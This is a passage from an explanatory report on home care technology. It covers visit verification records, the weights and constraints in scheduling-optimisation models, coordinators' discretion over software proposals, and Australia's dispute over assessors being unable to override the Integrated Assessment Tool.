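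Council officers said the records protected people too. Officers could use them to check a complaint that a worker had not turned up, which helped the worker if she had been there. When they suspected neglect, they could confirm that someone had been in the house, though not that the patient had received her medicine.

### What the interviews can support

These publications describe fewer independent cases than their number suggests. Walker's lost savings are one patient's experience, reported in the *Guardian*, in McCarty Carino's interview and in the articles by Shestack and by Aboulafia and Claypool. The three publications by Moore and Hayes use the same 14 worker interviews. Across the three American interview projects, at most 63 patients and workers spoke about verification.

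The American samples also over-represent patients who direct their own care. Miller and colleagues recruited through disability advocacy networks, unions, home care organisations and personal contacts, and completed only one interview in Texas. Eight of their 12 patients hired and dismissed all their own workers, as did nine of the 13 in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study, whereas less than a third of Medicaid home care patients direct their own care. Rigid time tracking harms these patients most. They also benefit least from alerts about missed visits, because they would notice a worker's absence themselves.

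Ruth would have been unlikely to take part in either study. The benefit for someone like her comes up second-hand, when a patient in Miller and colleagues' study describes a 90-year-old neighbour with Alzheimer's disease. His daughter used to ask him whether his aide had come, and he could not remember, but with verification she could find out. A sample of daughters might have produced much more favourable themes.

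Nine of the 23 people who discussed verification with Gallopyn and Iezzoni had something good to say about it, and the four satisfied workers were all agency employees. The objection about advocacy networks is also weaker for Hayes and Moore's study in England, which recruited workers through social media and local contacts and deliberately avoided employers and unions. Those workers still reported lost pay. However, five of the 14 had recently left agencies to work directly for patients, and people who leave probably have more complaints than those who stay.

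Small samples like these can show that a loss happens and how it passes from one party to another, but not how common it is or whether software caused it. Gallopyn and Iezzoni make the point about cause themselves, noting that if a programme forbids care outside the home, verification enforces a restriction that already existed. One way to separate the causes is to ask which complaints would remain if the software never made a mistake.

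| Complaint | Would perfect software end it? | What else would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the wrong clock-in time | Yes | Nothing |
| GPS places the worker next door | Yes | Nothing |
| The agency questions a clock-out at a restaurant | No | The rule on where visits may end |
| Some workers in Ohio and Illinois get no pay for going with patients to medical appointments | No | What the programme pays for |
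| The worker gets no pay for staying after a fall | No | What the council or agency pays for |

Software can improve. Colorado says it has repaired its missing locations, and Arkansas has changed its app. But mistakes in the record have become more costly because automatic claim denial has spread. Missouri's 13-day delay for corrected bills is within the one to three weeks that a patient had described five years earlier. The Missouri delay fell on agencies, and it reaches workers only where an agency can't or won't pay wages before the payer's money arrives.

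Ohio's later decisions are better evidence of priorities than any fault at a launch. Patients there told Miller and colleagues that GPS was the part they disliked most, and one worker said it did not trouble her because she clocked in by landline. The state still proposed compulsory GPS in 2026. Officials may think the extra protection against fraud justifies the burden on patients and workers, but by then that burden was no longer unforeseen.

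### What paper timesheets hid

Supporters of verification can fairly reply that paper timesheets caused problems too. One worker in Gallopyn and Iezzoni's study kept losing her timesheets or forgetting to hand them in, and liked having the record on a phone that was always with her. One of the English councils said monitoring reduced the pressure on patients to sign timesheets. A patient who depends on a worker for her next meal may find it hard to refuse to sign, even if the hours are wrong.

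Paper timesheets were also flexible because people could write down times that were not quite true. One worker told Miller and colleagues that she would write down 4:00 when she had stayed until 4:15 to finish cleaning out a refrigerator. Another recorded her usual hours when her patient had asked her to come an hour later because of a church event. The first entry gave the payer 15 minutes of free work, and the second harmed nobody. But a dishonest worker could have used the same sheet to claim an hour she never worked, and a patient like the neighbour with Alzheimer's would not have known.

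Many errors in paper records therefore harmed payers and patients who could not keep track of their visits. Electronic records have shifted some of that harm to workers and to patients who manage their own care. Patients as a whole could still be better off if the records expose enough missed visits and somebody responds in time, but none of these interview studies counted missed visits before and after the switch to electronic records.

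The same records could help workers more than they have so far. The quarter of an hour spent on the refrigerator disappeared on paper, but a clock-out at 4:15 preserves it. A day's clock-ins also show the gaps between visits, for which many English workers were paid nothing. *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work* (2025) examines how home care workers and their advocates might use data to improve working conditions, and warns that such data could expose sensitive information about vulnerable workers and patients. A first step with little of that risk would be to let each worker see her own clock-in and clock-out times, so that she can compare them with her pay.

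## Scheduling software and the weight it gives each party

Much of an English care worker's unpaid time falls between visits, and the schedule determines how much. The schedule sets which worker visits which patient, in what order and at what time. Software can compare far more combinations than a person can and pick the one with the best score, but people decide what counts towards the score and how much weight each factor gets.

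### The scheduling problem

Researchers call this the home care routing and scheduling problem. A program that solves it has to set three kinds of *decision variable*:

- *x*(*a*, *v*) is 1 if worker *a* makes visit *v*, and 0 if not.
- *y*(*a*, *u*, *v*) is 1 if worker *a* goes straight from visit *u* to visit *v*, and 0 if not.
- *t*(*v*) is the time when visit *v* starts.

Some conditions are *hard constraints*, which a schedule must meet whatever that costs the other goals. Typical ones are:

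- Each visit has exactly one worker, so *x*(*a*, *v*) adds up to 1 over all workers.
- *x*(*a*, *v*) is 0 if worker *a* lacks a skill that visit *v* requires.
- *t*(*v*) falls within the patient's time window, between the earliest and latest acceptable start.
- If *y*(*a*, *u*, *v*) is 1, visit *v* starts no earlier than the end of visit *u* plus the travel time between them.
- No worker exceeds her legal or contractual hours.

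Among the schedules that meet all these conditions, the program looks for the one with the lowest total cost:

*w*₁ × travel + *w*₂ × overtime + *w*₃ × breaks in continuity + *w*₄ × unmet preferences

Each *w* is a *weight*, a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to another. *Continuity of care* means that a patient sees the same worker, or only a few, across visits. Gong, Geng and colleagues, whose work began with a real home care provider in New York City, use much the same four terms. Their overtime term is the provider's own overtime cost, so overtime that someone else pays for would not count against a schedule.

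An agency can make a goal a hard constraint, give it a weight, or leave it out. That choice ranks the parties before the program computes a schedule. The program must satisfy hard constraints before any weighted goal, and it may sacrifice one weighted goal for another, depending on the numbers. A schedule will meet an omitted goal only by chance.

### Two workers and two patients

Suppose workers A and B each have time for one visit, and patients P and Q each need one. A is P's regular worker and B is Q's. The journeys take these times:

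| | To P | To Q |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Worker B | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |

Keeping both regular pairs takes 30 + 25 = 55 minutes of travel, while swapping them takes 10 + 10 = 20. If *w* is the weight on each relationship, measured in minutes of travel, swapping scores 20 + 2*w* because it breaks two relationships. The software keeps the pairs only if 20 + 2*w* is more than 55, that is, if *w* exceeds 17.5. Raising the weight from 17 to 18 therefore gives both patients their regular worker instead of an unfamiliar one.

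The agency can give the two patients different weights, but the software has to keep both pairs or neither. Suppose P has dementia and the agency gives her relationship with her regular worker a weight of 30, while Q hardly minds who comes and gets a weight of 6. The total of 36 exceeds the 35 minutes that swapping would save, so both patients keep their regular workers. If Q's weight drops to 4, the total falls to 34 and both patients lose their regular workers, although nothing about P has changed.

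If continuity were a hard constraint, the software would keep the pairs together even if the journeys took two hours, provided they fitted into the working day. But if A fell ill, no schedule would satisfy the constraint, and somebody would have to relax it or leave P without a visit. Without continuity in the program, the software would swap the workers every time.

### When nobody pays for travel

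Suppose the agency does not pay for travel and leaves it out of the objective. Keeping the pairs scores 0 and swapping scores 2*w*, so the software keeps them at any continuity weight above zero. P and Q see their regular workers, but A and B together travel 35 minutes a day more than they would after a swap. That adds 100 unpaid minutes to A's five-day week and 75 to B's. If continuity also has no weight, the two schedules tie and the software may return either one.

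Ignoring workers' time can therefore help patients, at least at first. If the agency paid for travel at a hypothetical $15 an hour, the regular pairs would cost it $8.75 more a day, and it would have to decide whether continuity was worth the money. When travel is unpaid, continuity costs the agency nothing extra. The benefit to patients may not last, because workers who spend too long on unpaid travel may quit.

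An agency might still include unpaid travel in the objective, since shorter journeys leave more time for visits it can bill. Leaving travel out of the objective is also less harmful than leaving it out of the timetable. Software that ignores A's journey when it compares schedules can still allow her 30 minutes to reach P, unlike the schedules of the English agencies that Moore and Hayes studied.

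*A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing of home healthcare* (2024) cites a finding by Holm and Angelsen that home care workers in Norway spend 22% of their time in vehicles, or about an hour and three quarters of an eight-hour shift. The paper calls this "non-value added time", which is reasonable from the agency's side, but a worker might say that she can't do the job without traveling.

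### Putting continuity first

With a strict order of priorities, nobody has to decide how many minutes a relationship is worth. Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, compared such an order with an existing weighted method. The weighted method subtracts one point for each additional worker a patient sees and adds zero to four points per visit for how well the worker suits the service. Giving one of Ruth's visits to a stranger who scores two points higher than Denise would therefore improve the total.

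The alternative runs in three stages. The program first finds the fewest possible breaks in continuity. Among the schedules that achieve this minimum, it finds those with the least overtime, and among those it picks the one with the best match between workers and services. It therefore never accepts an extra break in continuity to improve the matching.

Kieu and colleagues tested both methods on 48 artificial cases, with 30 or 40 patients and 10 to 25 workers who had little spare time. The strict order reduced breaks in continuity in 43 cases and overtime in 47. The median reductions were 5.5 breaks and 12 units of overtime, where a unit is one service. The match between workers and services got worse in all 48, by a median of 6.3%.

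Larger weights brought the weighted method closer to the strict order. Multiplying the weights on continuity and overtime by eight gave the same result as the strict order in 25 of the 48 cases, but no weights that Kieu and colleagues tried matched it in all 48. Putting overtime ahead of continuity changed the result in only three cases, each time adding one break in continuity to save one unit of overtime. Continuity and low overtime therefore seldom conflicted in these tests, though both conflicted with a good match. However, the model does not include travel routes, and the workers' and patients' interests conflict over travel in the example of A and B.

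The measure of continuity is also a proxy. For each patient and type of service, it counts the different workers in the week and subtracts one. If Denise makes four of Ruth's five bathing visits and a stranger makes the fifth, the score is one, the same as if they split the visits three to two. If one stranger makes all five, the score is zero, the best possible, because the formula does not include who came the week before. Ruth could also have one worker for bathing and another for meals without any penalty.

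*Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) makes continuity, punctuality and a suitable match hard constraints because they affect patients' health. Within those constraints, the program maximises profit, which is revenue from patients minus wages and travel costs. It also selects which new patients the agency should accept. The constraints strongly protect existing patients, but the program can reject a new patient if meeting the constraints for that patient would be unprofitable.

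### Equal shares for patients and workers

Firouz, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Equity, Efficiency, and Efficacy in Home Health Care*, try to represent the agency, its workers and its patients in one objective. They point out that the three groups' interests often conflict and that most earlier models took the agency's side. Their program chooses how many hours each worker gives each patient so as to maximise

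Σ *p*ⱼ*β*ⱼ − *θ* Σ (*β* − *β*ⱼ) − *α* Σ (*u* − *u*ᵢ)

Here *β*ⱼ is the share of patient *j*'s requested hours that she receives, and *β* is the highest share that any patient receives. *u*ᵢ is the share of worker *i*'s available hours that the agency uses, and *u* is the highest share for any worker. The first term is efficiency, the second penalises unequal treatment of patients (equity), and the third penalises unequal use of workers (efficacy). The penalties *θ* and *α* set how much the two kinds of inequality count.

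In an invented case, two patients each want ten hours of care. An hour costs the agency $25 for the nearby patient and $50 for the distant one, and the budget is $450. If *p* is 1 for both patients and the workers' term is ignored, giving the nearby patient all ten hours and the distant one four scores 1.4 − 0.6*θ*, while giving each of them six hours scores 1.2. The program chooses equal shares if *θ* is more than one third. The nearby patient then loses four hours and the distant one gains only two, because the distant patient's care costs twice as much.

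The first term can serve different parties depending on who uses the model. Firouz and colleagues suggest that *p*ⱼ could stand for the patient's welfare at a non-profit agency and for profit at a commercial one. The formula would look the same, but the commercial version would give more weight to patients whose payers pay more.

The model treats preferences as hard limits on how many workers a patient sees and how many patients a worker has, but it does not guarantee the hours of care. If Ruth said she would accept at most two workers, the program would leave some of her hours unfilled rather than send a third. She might prefer a third worker to a morning in bed without help, but the model has no way to record that. The workers' term evens out how fully the agency uses each worker's available hours but leaves out unpaid travel. The draft contains no numerical results, so it cannot show how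 often these goals conflict or how much equality would typically set back the other goals.

### Patients outside the circle

An agency's scheduling objective can leave out the patients it turns away. Khorasanian, Patrick and Sauré (2024, *Dynamic Home Care Routing and Scheduling with Uncertain Number of Visits*) worked with a non-profit home health provider in Canada on a model with a single nurse. New referrals arrive every day, and nobody knows in advance how many visits each patient will need. The program accepts or refuses each referral, picks a day for the first visit and plans the nurse's route. It can also pass a visit to an on-call nurse, but it can't drop a patient mid-treatment.

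The main version assigns a penalty of 5 to each hour of care the program refuses, 10 to each hour given to the on-call nurse, 2 to each hour of overtime and 0.1 to each hour of travel. The on-call penalty covers both the extra expense and the break in continuity. If a patient will probably need eight half-hour visits, refusing her adds a penalty of 20, and sending the on-call nurse to one visit adds 5. Leaving aside travel and a small discount for later penalties, refusing her has the lower penalty if accepting her would push more than four visits onto the on-call nurse.

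The cost of refusal represents the provider's lost profit. It is the same whether the patient finds another nurse the next day or spends another month in hospital, because the model does not track patients after a refusal. Khorasanian and colleagues note in their introduction that poor scheduling can delay hospital discharges, but the objective has no term for such delays.

The simulations covered this policy and a simple rule that imitates the provider's current practice. In the main test, new referrals brought an average of 8.5 hours of care a day. The table's third row shows the length of the nurse's working day minus travel time.

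| Average hours a day | Current practice | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Care refused | 0.29 | 2.40 |
| Care passed to the on-call nurse | 1.87 | 0.08 |
| Care from the regular nurse | 6.28 | 6.08 |
| Travel | 1.46 | 1.31 |

The new policy lowered the total cost by an average of 28.6%, mainly by refusing patients whom the on-call nurse would otherwise have had to help. The regular nurse gave slightly less care than before, and patients as a whole received about two hours less a day. On these averages, current practice would have the lower total cost if an hour of refused care cost more than about 8.5 instead of 5, although a policy recalculated for that higher cost would also refuse fewer patients.

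Giving more weight to continuity can make it harder for new patients to get care. When Khorasanian and colleagues doubled the cost of using the on-call nurse, refused care rose from 0.29 to 1.25 hours a day under the rule that imitates current practice. Existing patients saw their regular nurse more often, partly because fewer new patients were competing for her time.

Distance largely decides whom the new policy refuses. It accepts every referral inside an inner circle around the nurse's home and rejects every referral beyond an outer one, and between the two its decision depends on how busy she is. Khorasanian and colleagues had given travel a very low weight so that it would not cause refusals, but the length of the shift is a hard constraint, and driving takes up part of it. In an eight-hour day of half-hour visits, a nurse can fit in 15 visits if the patients are all in a place 15 minutes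 away, which averages two minutes of travel per visit, but only 12 if the place is an hour away, which averages ten.

Allowing up to two hours of overtime reduced refusals in the main test to almost nothing. The nurse then worked an average of 1.46 extra hours a day, so patients gained access to care and she lost free time. The provider would have to pay for that time, but at these weights the program penalizes an hour of overtime only a fifth as much as an hour with the on-call nurse.

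A patient refused in this model could still receive care. Khorasanian and colleagues suggest using the circles to decide how several nurses' areas should overlap, so that a patient too far from one nurse might live close to another. They leave it to future research to measure fairness and add it to the objective to reduce the bias against distant patients. Until then, refusing a patient who lives far from every nurse affects the objective only through the provider's lost profit.

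### Software in use in the Nordic countries

The models by Kieu, Firouz and Khorasanian are research models rather than deployed systems, but Sweden has used scheduling software in home care for more than two decades. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes one such system, Laps Care, in *O.R. Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Health Care*. Stockholm introduced it in some of its home care units in 2003, replacing early-morning meetings where staff planned the day's visits. The software assigns the visits and calculates travel times by car, by bicycle or on foot.

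By about 2008, some 200 units with 4,000 workers were using it. INFORMS reports that planning took two thirds less time, efficiency rose by 10 to 15%, and municipalities saved €20 million to €30 million a year. *Operations Research Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Care*, a paper on the same system, gives the same efficiency and savings figures. The efficiency gain could come from shorter journeys, which workers would probably welcome, or from cutting the spare time between visits, which they might not.

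Continuity seems to be a goal of this planning rather than a guarantee, since INFORMS defines it as minimizing the number of different workers who visit each patient. INFORMS says that continuity, workload fairness and missed visits all improved considerably, but gives no figures.

The INFORMS account is a success story that appears beside an invitation to enter the society's annual prize, so it is weak evidence about drawbacks. The savings are also hard to generalise. They come to €5,000 to €7,500 per worker, but Stockholm expected to save the same total from a further 15,000 workers, which is only about €1,300 to €2,000 each.

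In Finland, Johan Groop, Jan Holmström and two colleagues did field research that started from the workers' side. According to Aalto University's *Improved home care services and reduced workload for carers*, they wanted carers to fare better at work and each patient to get the right care at the right time. They changed how the work was organised as well as explaining it. Schedules can be improved by means other than better software. If too many patients need help at eight in the morning, changing the software's weights will not add workers at that hour.

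### When workers negotiate their own shifts

Most research on giving workers a say in scheduling comes from hospitals and care homes, where the conflicts are over shifts rather than routes. Scheduling software for these workplaces often leaves out workers' wishes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 12 ward managers and four nurses. The prototype suggests changes to a monthly schedule that reduce overstaffing, understaffing and breaches of rules, such as the limit of five working days in a row. A manager can accept or decline each suggestion.

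The prototype's objective does not include nurses' wishes. Half of the participants favoured working with AI as long as it could take account of individual preferences and fairness. One participant worried that a personnel department might use an optimised schedule to justify cutting staff, but did not expect this to happen.

Some versions of the prototype gave a short explanation for each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants liked the explanations but accepted about the same number of suggestions with or without them, roughly 4.5 out of six. Eye tracking showed that they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the schedule when they had explanations. The explanations cover only the goals the software is set to optimize. If a suggested change ruins a nurse's childcare arrangements, the explanation won't include that, and a manager who spends less time looking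 at the schedule may be less likely to notice.

Adding wishes to the objective would raise the question of how to weigh them. For *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020) interviewed three healthcare workers and asked another 51 to judge invented disputes over a day off. When asked in general terms, most said a fair schedule treats everyone equally. In specific disputes, they thought it fairest to favour the person with the greater need, such as a doctor's appointment. A program can easily count each worker's past days off, but to compare needs it would have to collect private information and judge it.

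The same participants rated decisions that colleagues made together at 4.84 out of 7 for fairness, and decisions by the system at 4.33. This difference is tentative, because it is significant at the usual 5% level only if one assumes its direction in advance. Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2022), in *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning*, found stronger support in an experiment with 94 healthcare workers, where negotiation did better than full automation on well-being, fairness and team spirit. But these participants were also responding to written scenarios and did not have to work the resulting shifts.

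*Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) describes a field study that introduced a shared planning app in one unit of a German retirement community for nine months. Workers could use the app to request time off, and if their requests clashed, it showed them who else was involved and suggested solutions. A central planner remained legally responsible for the schedule and could still change it.

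Eleven workers made 105 requests and five made none. The most active worker made 26, more than the ten least active combined. Nobody used the feature for resolving conflicts. Workers preferred to avoid clashes, for example by moving a private appointment when they saw that a colleague had already asked for the day. Managers had chosen this unit for its good team climate, so other teams might be less accommodating.

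The uneven requests show a risk in putting preferences into an objective. One worker saw her partner only every second weekend but made only one request in nine months, because she was too proud to ask for time off for an ordinary outing. If software gave every recorded wish the same weight, it would favour people who plan ahead and feel comfortable asking. The same is probably true of patients, and Ruth might never tell the agency that she wants to get up earlier.

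Self-scheduling can also fail outright. The 2022 paper describes an earlier case in which more than 70 nurses were supposed to fill in most of the schedule themselves. After a while they left shifts uncovered and stopped resolving conflicts, and the head nurse went back to the old method. An agency that gave its workers this much control would still need someone to make sure every patient had a visit.

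Home care workers also have fewer chances to negotiate face to face, because they spend the day in separate homes. When they do trade visits, the trade directly changes which worker each patient sees. In the example, swapping would save A 20 minutes and B 15, so both would have reason to do it. P and Q would each get an unfamiliar worker, and A and B could agree to the swap without asking either patient.

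## How coordinators settle what the software cannot

If two workers want to trade visits, the agency's coordinator usually has to agree. She also decides what to do when the software proposes a visit she expects to go badly. Her power to depart from the software's proposals is called *discretion*.

Suppose the software picks Marta, an invented worker, to stand in for Denise. If the coordinator remembers that Ruth is afraid of Marta and sends somebody else, she is using discretion. If the software picked Marta because someone had mistyped Ruth's address, the coordinator can correct the data and run the program again, but the program still makes the choice. In a formal appeal, someone else, such as a hearing officer, reviews the decision under legal rules. The limits on manual edits in New Jersey and Michigan apply only to corrections of visit records, so the coordinator can still decide who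 visits whom.

### Logistics and matchmaking

Steup and Jung (2025) interviewed 18 workers and coordinators at three American agencies, and describe coordinators as both logisticians and matchmakers. Coordinators have to cover every visit with a worker who is free, qualified and close enough, and who also gets along with the patient well enough to help with tasks like bathing. The fastest way to cover a visit is often to send someone who is a poor match for the patient.

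Software can do much of this. HHAeXchange, which supplies the Texas verification system, also sells a matching tool. Its *Why We Built CareMatch* lists availability, compatibility, geography, skills and language among the things a coordinator otherwise has to keep in her head. Most of these are easy to store in a database, but some of what she knows is not. In this invented case, Denise is ill again and three people could replace her.

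| Substitute | What the software records | What the coordinator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | Free at 8:00, ten minutes away | Ruth refused to let her help with washing last spring |
| Carol | Free at 9:30, 25 minutes away | Ruth has met her twice and recognises her voice |
| Sam | Day off, but willing, 20 minutes away | He always says yes, and has given up his last three days off |

Marta is the obvious choice on the recorded facts. Sending Carol gives Ruth someone she knows but leaves her in bed for another hour and a half, unless her daughter drives over. Sending Sam gets Ruth up on time, but he loses his day off and the agency may have to pay overtime. A weighted objective would need a number set in advance for how many minutes in bed a familiar worker is worth, whereas the coordinator can ring Ruth's daughter and ask.

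HHAeXchange says that its AI "can even confirm the shift", while the coordinator manages the relationship and steps in when a situation is not straightforward. But sending Marta looks straightforward in the software's data. If the software confirms her automatically, the coordinator may hear about it only when Ruth's daughter complains. The coordinator's judgment is of little use unless she sees the proposed assignment before the worker sets off.

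Interviews at three agencies can show what kinds of judgement coordinators make, but not whether those judgements are better than the software's. Skedulo, which sells scheduling software, accepts that experienced schedulers have judgement worth protecting but calls it a mistake to assume the optimiser is wrong when it disagrees with them. The company favours evaluating past schedules against the customer's own goals. This is a sensible way to catch a coordinator who wastes an hour of driving out of habit, but it cannot detect a good reason that the goals leave out. If the agency's only stated goal is to reduce travel, and a coordinator keeps A and B with their regular patients because P has dementia, the coordinator's schedule will look 35 minutes worse than the software's.

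*Which factors are related to Finnish home care workers’ job satisfaction* (2020) reports that workers felt like pawns at the bottom of a hierarchy when a central system planned their day. They said they were always in a hurry, with too much time on the road and too little with patients. According to the study, this is largely because planning systems cannot capture all the subtle details of the work. But the workers also complained about bad management, which could cause the same problems.

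### Work that no app records

Much of what a coordinator needs to know comes from workers, and little of it reaches her through an app. Ming, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *I Go Beyond and Beyond*, interviewed 13 aides employed by agencies in New York City, between April and August 2021. They asked about *invisible work*, meaning work that is essential to the job but that employers, patients and policymakers do not recognise. They found four kinds:

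- Aides managed emotions. They calmed agitated patients with dementia and controlled their own reactions to racist incidents.
- They did extra work out of attachment to patients, and covered for other aides out of solidarity, even when nobody paid them.
- They negotiated with families, asking relatives for help while repeatedly having to explain which tasks were theirs.
- They looked things up on Google or YouTube when they felt that their agency had not given them enough support.

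An aide's care plan lists tasks such as a sponge bath, a temperature reading and a meal. She reports finished tasks on a paper checklist, by entering codes on a telephone or through an app. If Denise spends the first 20 minutes of a visit persuading Ruth that she is not a burglar, the app will show only the bath and breakfast. A substitute who reads the record will learn which tasks to do but not how to persuade Ruth to let her in.

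All 13 aides were English-speaking women of colour. Staff at two agencies identified aides willing to take part but never learned which ones did. This method could favour aides on good terms with their employers, so it probably did not exaggerate complaints about support. The sample is too small to show how much time invisible work takes.

Ming and colleagues are cautious about solving this by adding the hidden work to the app. They cite a classification of nursing work that made some hidden activities official, which let managers curtail or control them. The same could happen in Ruth's case. If the record shows 20 minutes of reassurance in a two-hour visit, her plan might add time to her assessment, but it might equally ask why a bath took only 25 minutes when it allows 35. Denise would have good reason to want control over who sees that entry, since the coordinator could use it to prepare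 a substitute but the payer could use it to cut Ruth's hours.

Software that writes the notes could make this worse. *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an analysis of AI in the work of nursing assistants, argues that automatic notes replace the burden of writing with the burden of checking. If an aide cannot correct a note, the error stays in the record and can mislead everyone who relies on it later, so even a careful coordinator may send the wrong person.

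### Workers who do not know that software is choosing

Solano-Kamaiko, Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 home care workers, agency staff and worker advocates about AI. The workers did not know that agencies were already using it, mainly to match people to shifts. They also did not understand how AI systems worked, what could happen to their data or why a system might keep it.

This makes it hard to ask a coordinator to depart from the software's choice. Suppose Denise's hours fall from 30 a week to 22. The software may have ranked her lower because she declined two evening visits, the coordinator may prefer somebody else, or the agency may have lost a patient. Denise would probably ask the coordinator about the last two, but she would not think to ask about a ranking she had never heard of.

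Participants feared that agencies would hold workers responsible for the AI's mistakes, and that workers would have to prove the AI wrong. To do that, Denise would need to know which shifts the software had considered her for, what it had recorded about her and who got the shifts instead. The agency holds all of this. The interviews show that participants expect this burden, but not how often workers have faced it.

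Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*. They reviewed research on AI in social work, teaching and home health care, and argue that when managers underrate what workers know, developers leave those workers out of the design, and the resulting tool makes their knowledge even harder to see. The recurring failures they list include forcing workers to use a tool and blaming them for its faults. In home health care, they focus mainly on workers' exclusion from design. Their example of unwarranted blame comes from schools, where developers and districts often blame a product's failures on teachers' incompetence.

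Some care workers may have no coordinator to ask. Fairwork, a research project that studies platform work, describes apps that process documents for workers who care for older people, reschedule their shifts and alert them if they are too far away to reach the next patient on time. Such an app can take over a coordinator's logistical work without taking over the job of matching workers with patients.

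Participants in the study by Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues wanted new regulations and democratic control over how agencies deploy AI. A simpler first step would be to tell workers when software has ranked them for a shift and who can change the result. If workers don't know this, discretion mainly helps people the coordinator already listens to.

### Does a human in the loop protect everyone?

A *human in the loop* is a person who takes part in an automated decision, usually by reviewing the result before it takes effect. People often propose this as a safeguard for everyone the decision affects. A coordinator can spare Ruth a morning with Marta, but there are three reasons to doubt that coordinators protect all four parties.

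The coordinator works for the agency. She may be fond of Ruth and still have orders to avoid overtime, and she can't change Ruth's approved hours or the payer's verification rules. She mostly decides how patients and workers share an inconvenience. If there are too few workers at eight o'clock, she can choose who waits, but she cannot make the payer fund a higher wage that might attract more workers.

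Rejecting a proposal also takes time. Suppose a coordinator has an hour to fill 12 gaps in the morning's schedule. Accepting a proposal takes one minute, while rejecting it, ringing round and rearranging other visits takes 15. Accepting all 12 would take 12 minutes, and each rejection adds 14, so she can reject at most three, for a total of 54 minutes. She has to accept the other nine whatever she thinks of them, though an auditor would see that a person had approved all 12.

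Those three may go to the patients in most danger or to the families who ring most often. Ruth's daughter might ring, but a patient with no relatives and a poor memory won't. Coordinators can also favour or burden particular workers. One who keeps giving a friend the shorter journeys has broken no rule. Skedulo says that cancellations and sick days have tended to fall on the same few workers. It has a product to sell, but the claim is plausible, because a coordinator who has to fill a shift at short notice will be tempted to ring a worker like Sam.

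Matching workers to patients can hide racial discrimination, which is worse than favouritism. A patient might refuse Black workers, and a coordinator who wants to avoid a dispute could stop sending them. The matches would look good on the schedule, and the workers would see only that they had fewer hours. A fixed rule against using race would at least give them grounds to complain.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) raises a similar concern about public employment services. It warns that an algorithm's biases may reinforce caseworkers' own prejudices, so that together they treat some groups worse. It also cites a study of a Polish system in which counsellors grew more suspicious of job seekers who asked how the system had reached its decisions. The warning about Austria was a prediction, and neither case concerns home care. Still, a worker who depends on her coordinator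 for next week's shifts might reasonably hesitate to ask why the software had passed her over.

The best reply to all this is that fixed rules cannot capture relational knowledge, meaning what people learn about each other by dealing with each other. An agency can add a field for "has a dog" or "speaks Spanish" more easily than one for a quarrel last Tuesday that may be over by Friday. Some facts are also too private to record. Ruth's daughter may tell a trusted coordinator that her mother is frightened of men, and why, but might never put it on a form the payer can read.

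This reply supports letting coordinators keep their discretion, but with checks. An agency could record who gained and who lost each time a coordinator departed from the software's proposal, without recording the private reason. If 40 departures in a month benefited the same eight patients, a manager could ask why. The records would also reveal any pattern of lost shifts among Black workers. They would need to include the proposals that coordinators accepted, because people are neglected mostly when nobody makes an exception for them.

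### The override dispute in Australia

In Australia, human assessors take part in every home care assessment but are not allowed to change the result. The dispute is over the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) used in the Support at Home programme, which funds care for older people. An assessor visits or calls the older person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification and another a priority category. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reports that ongoing support has eight funding levels. The responsible government department says the IAT is not AI because it follows rules set out in legislation.

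HelloCare found that official guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove this override in the run-up to the May 2024 budget. If both accounts are right, the government had decided to abolish the power about a year before it issued the guidance. The ban on overrides took effect on 1 November 2025 with the new Aged Care Act.

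According to an internal email of October 2025 released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), a human "assessment delegate" decides each person's classification under section 78 of the Act. The delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, and the rules prescribe the algorithm. The delegate therefore has a legal duty to decide but no discretion.

Ministers and officials have defended the tool by pointing to what assessors put into it. In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because assessors must first document their advice (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed assessors when results were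 wrong. The assessors are blamed for results they cannot change, which is close to what the American home care workers feared.

The department responded by letting assessors edit completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thinks this creates inefficiency and avoids the deeper questions. Editing helps if an assessor ticked "walks unaided" by mistake. But if every answer is right and the algorithm still gives too little weight to dementia, an assessor could get Ruth more care only by making her look worse on paper than she is. An override would keep her answers accurate and record the disagreement.

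The tool's error rate is still unknown. Aged Care Insite points out that the IAT combines 11 validated assessment tools and that their errors compound. If, as a hypothetical, each tool were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people, though many errors would be too small to change anyone's funding level. HelloCare (2026) reports that the Older Person's Advocacy Network handled about 7,500 requests for help with home support in the three months after the tool's introduction, roughly 50% more than in the previous quarter. Some of that increase would probably have followed any large reform.

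The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produce results. The Ombudsman did not test whether those results were clinically correct. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

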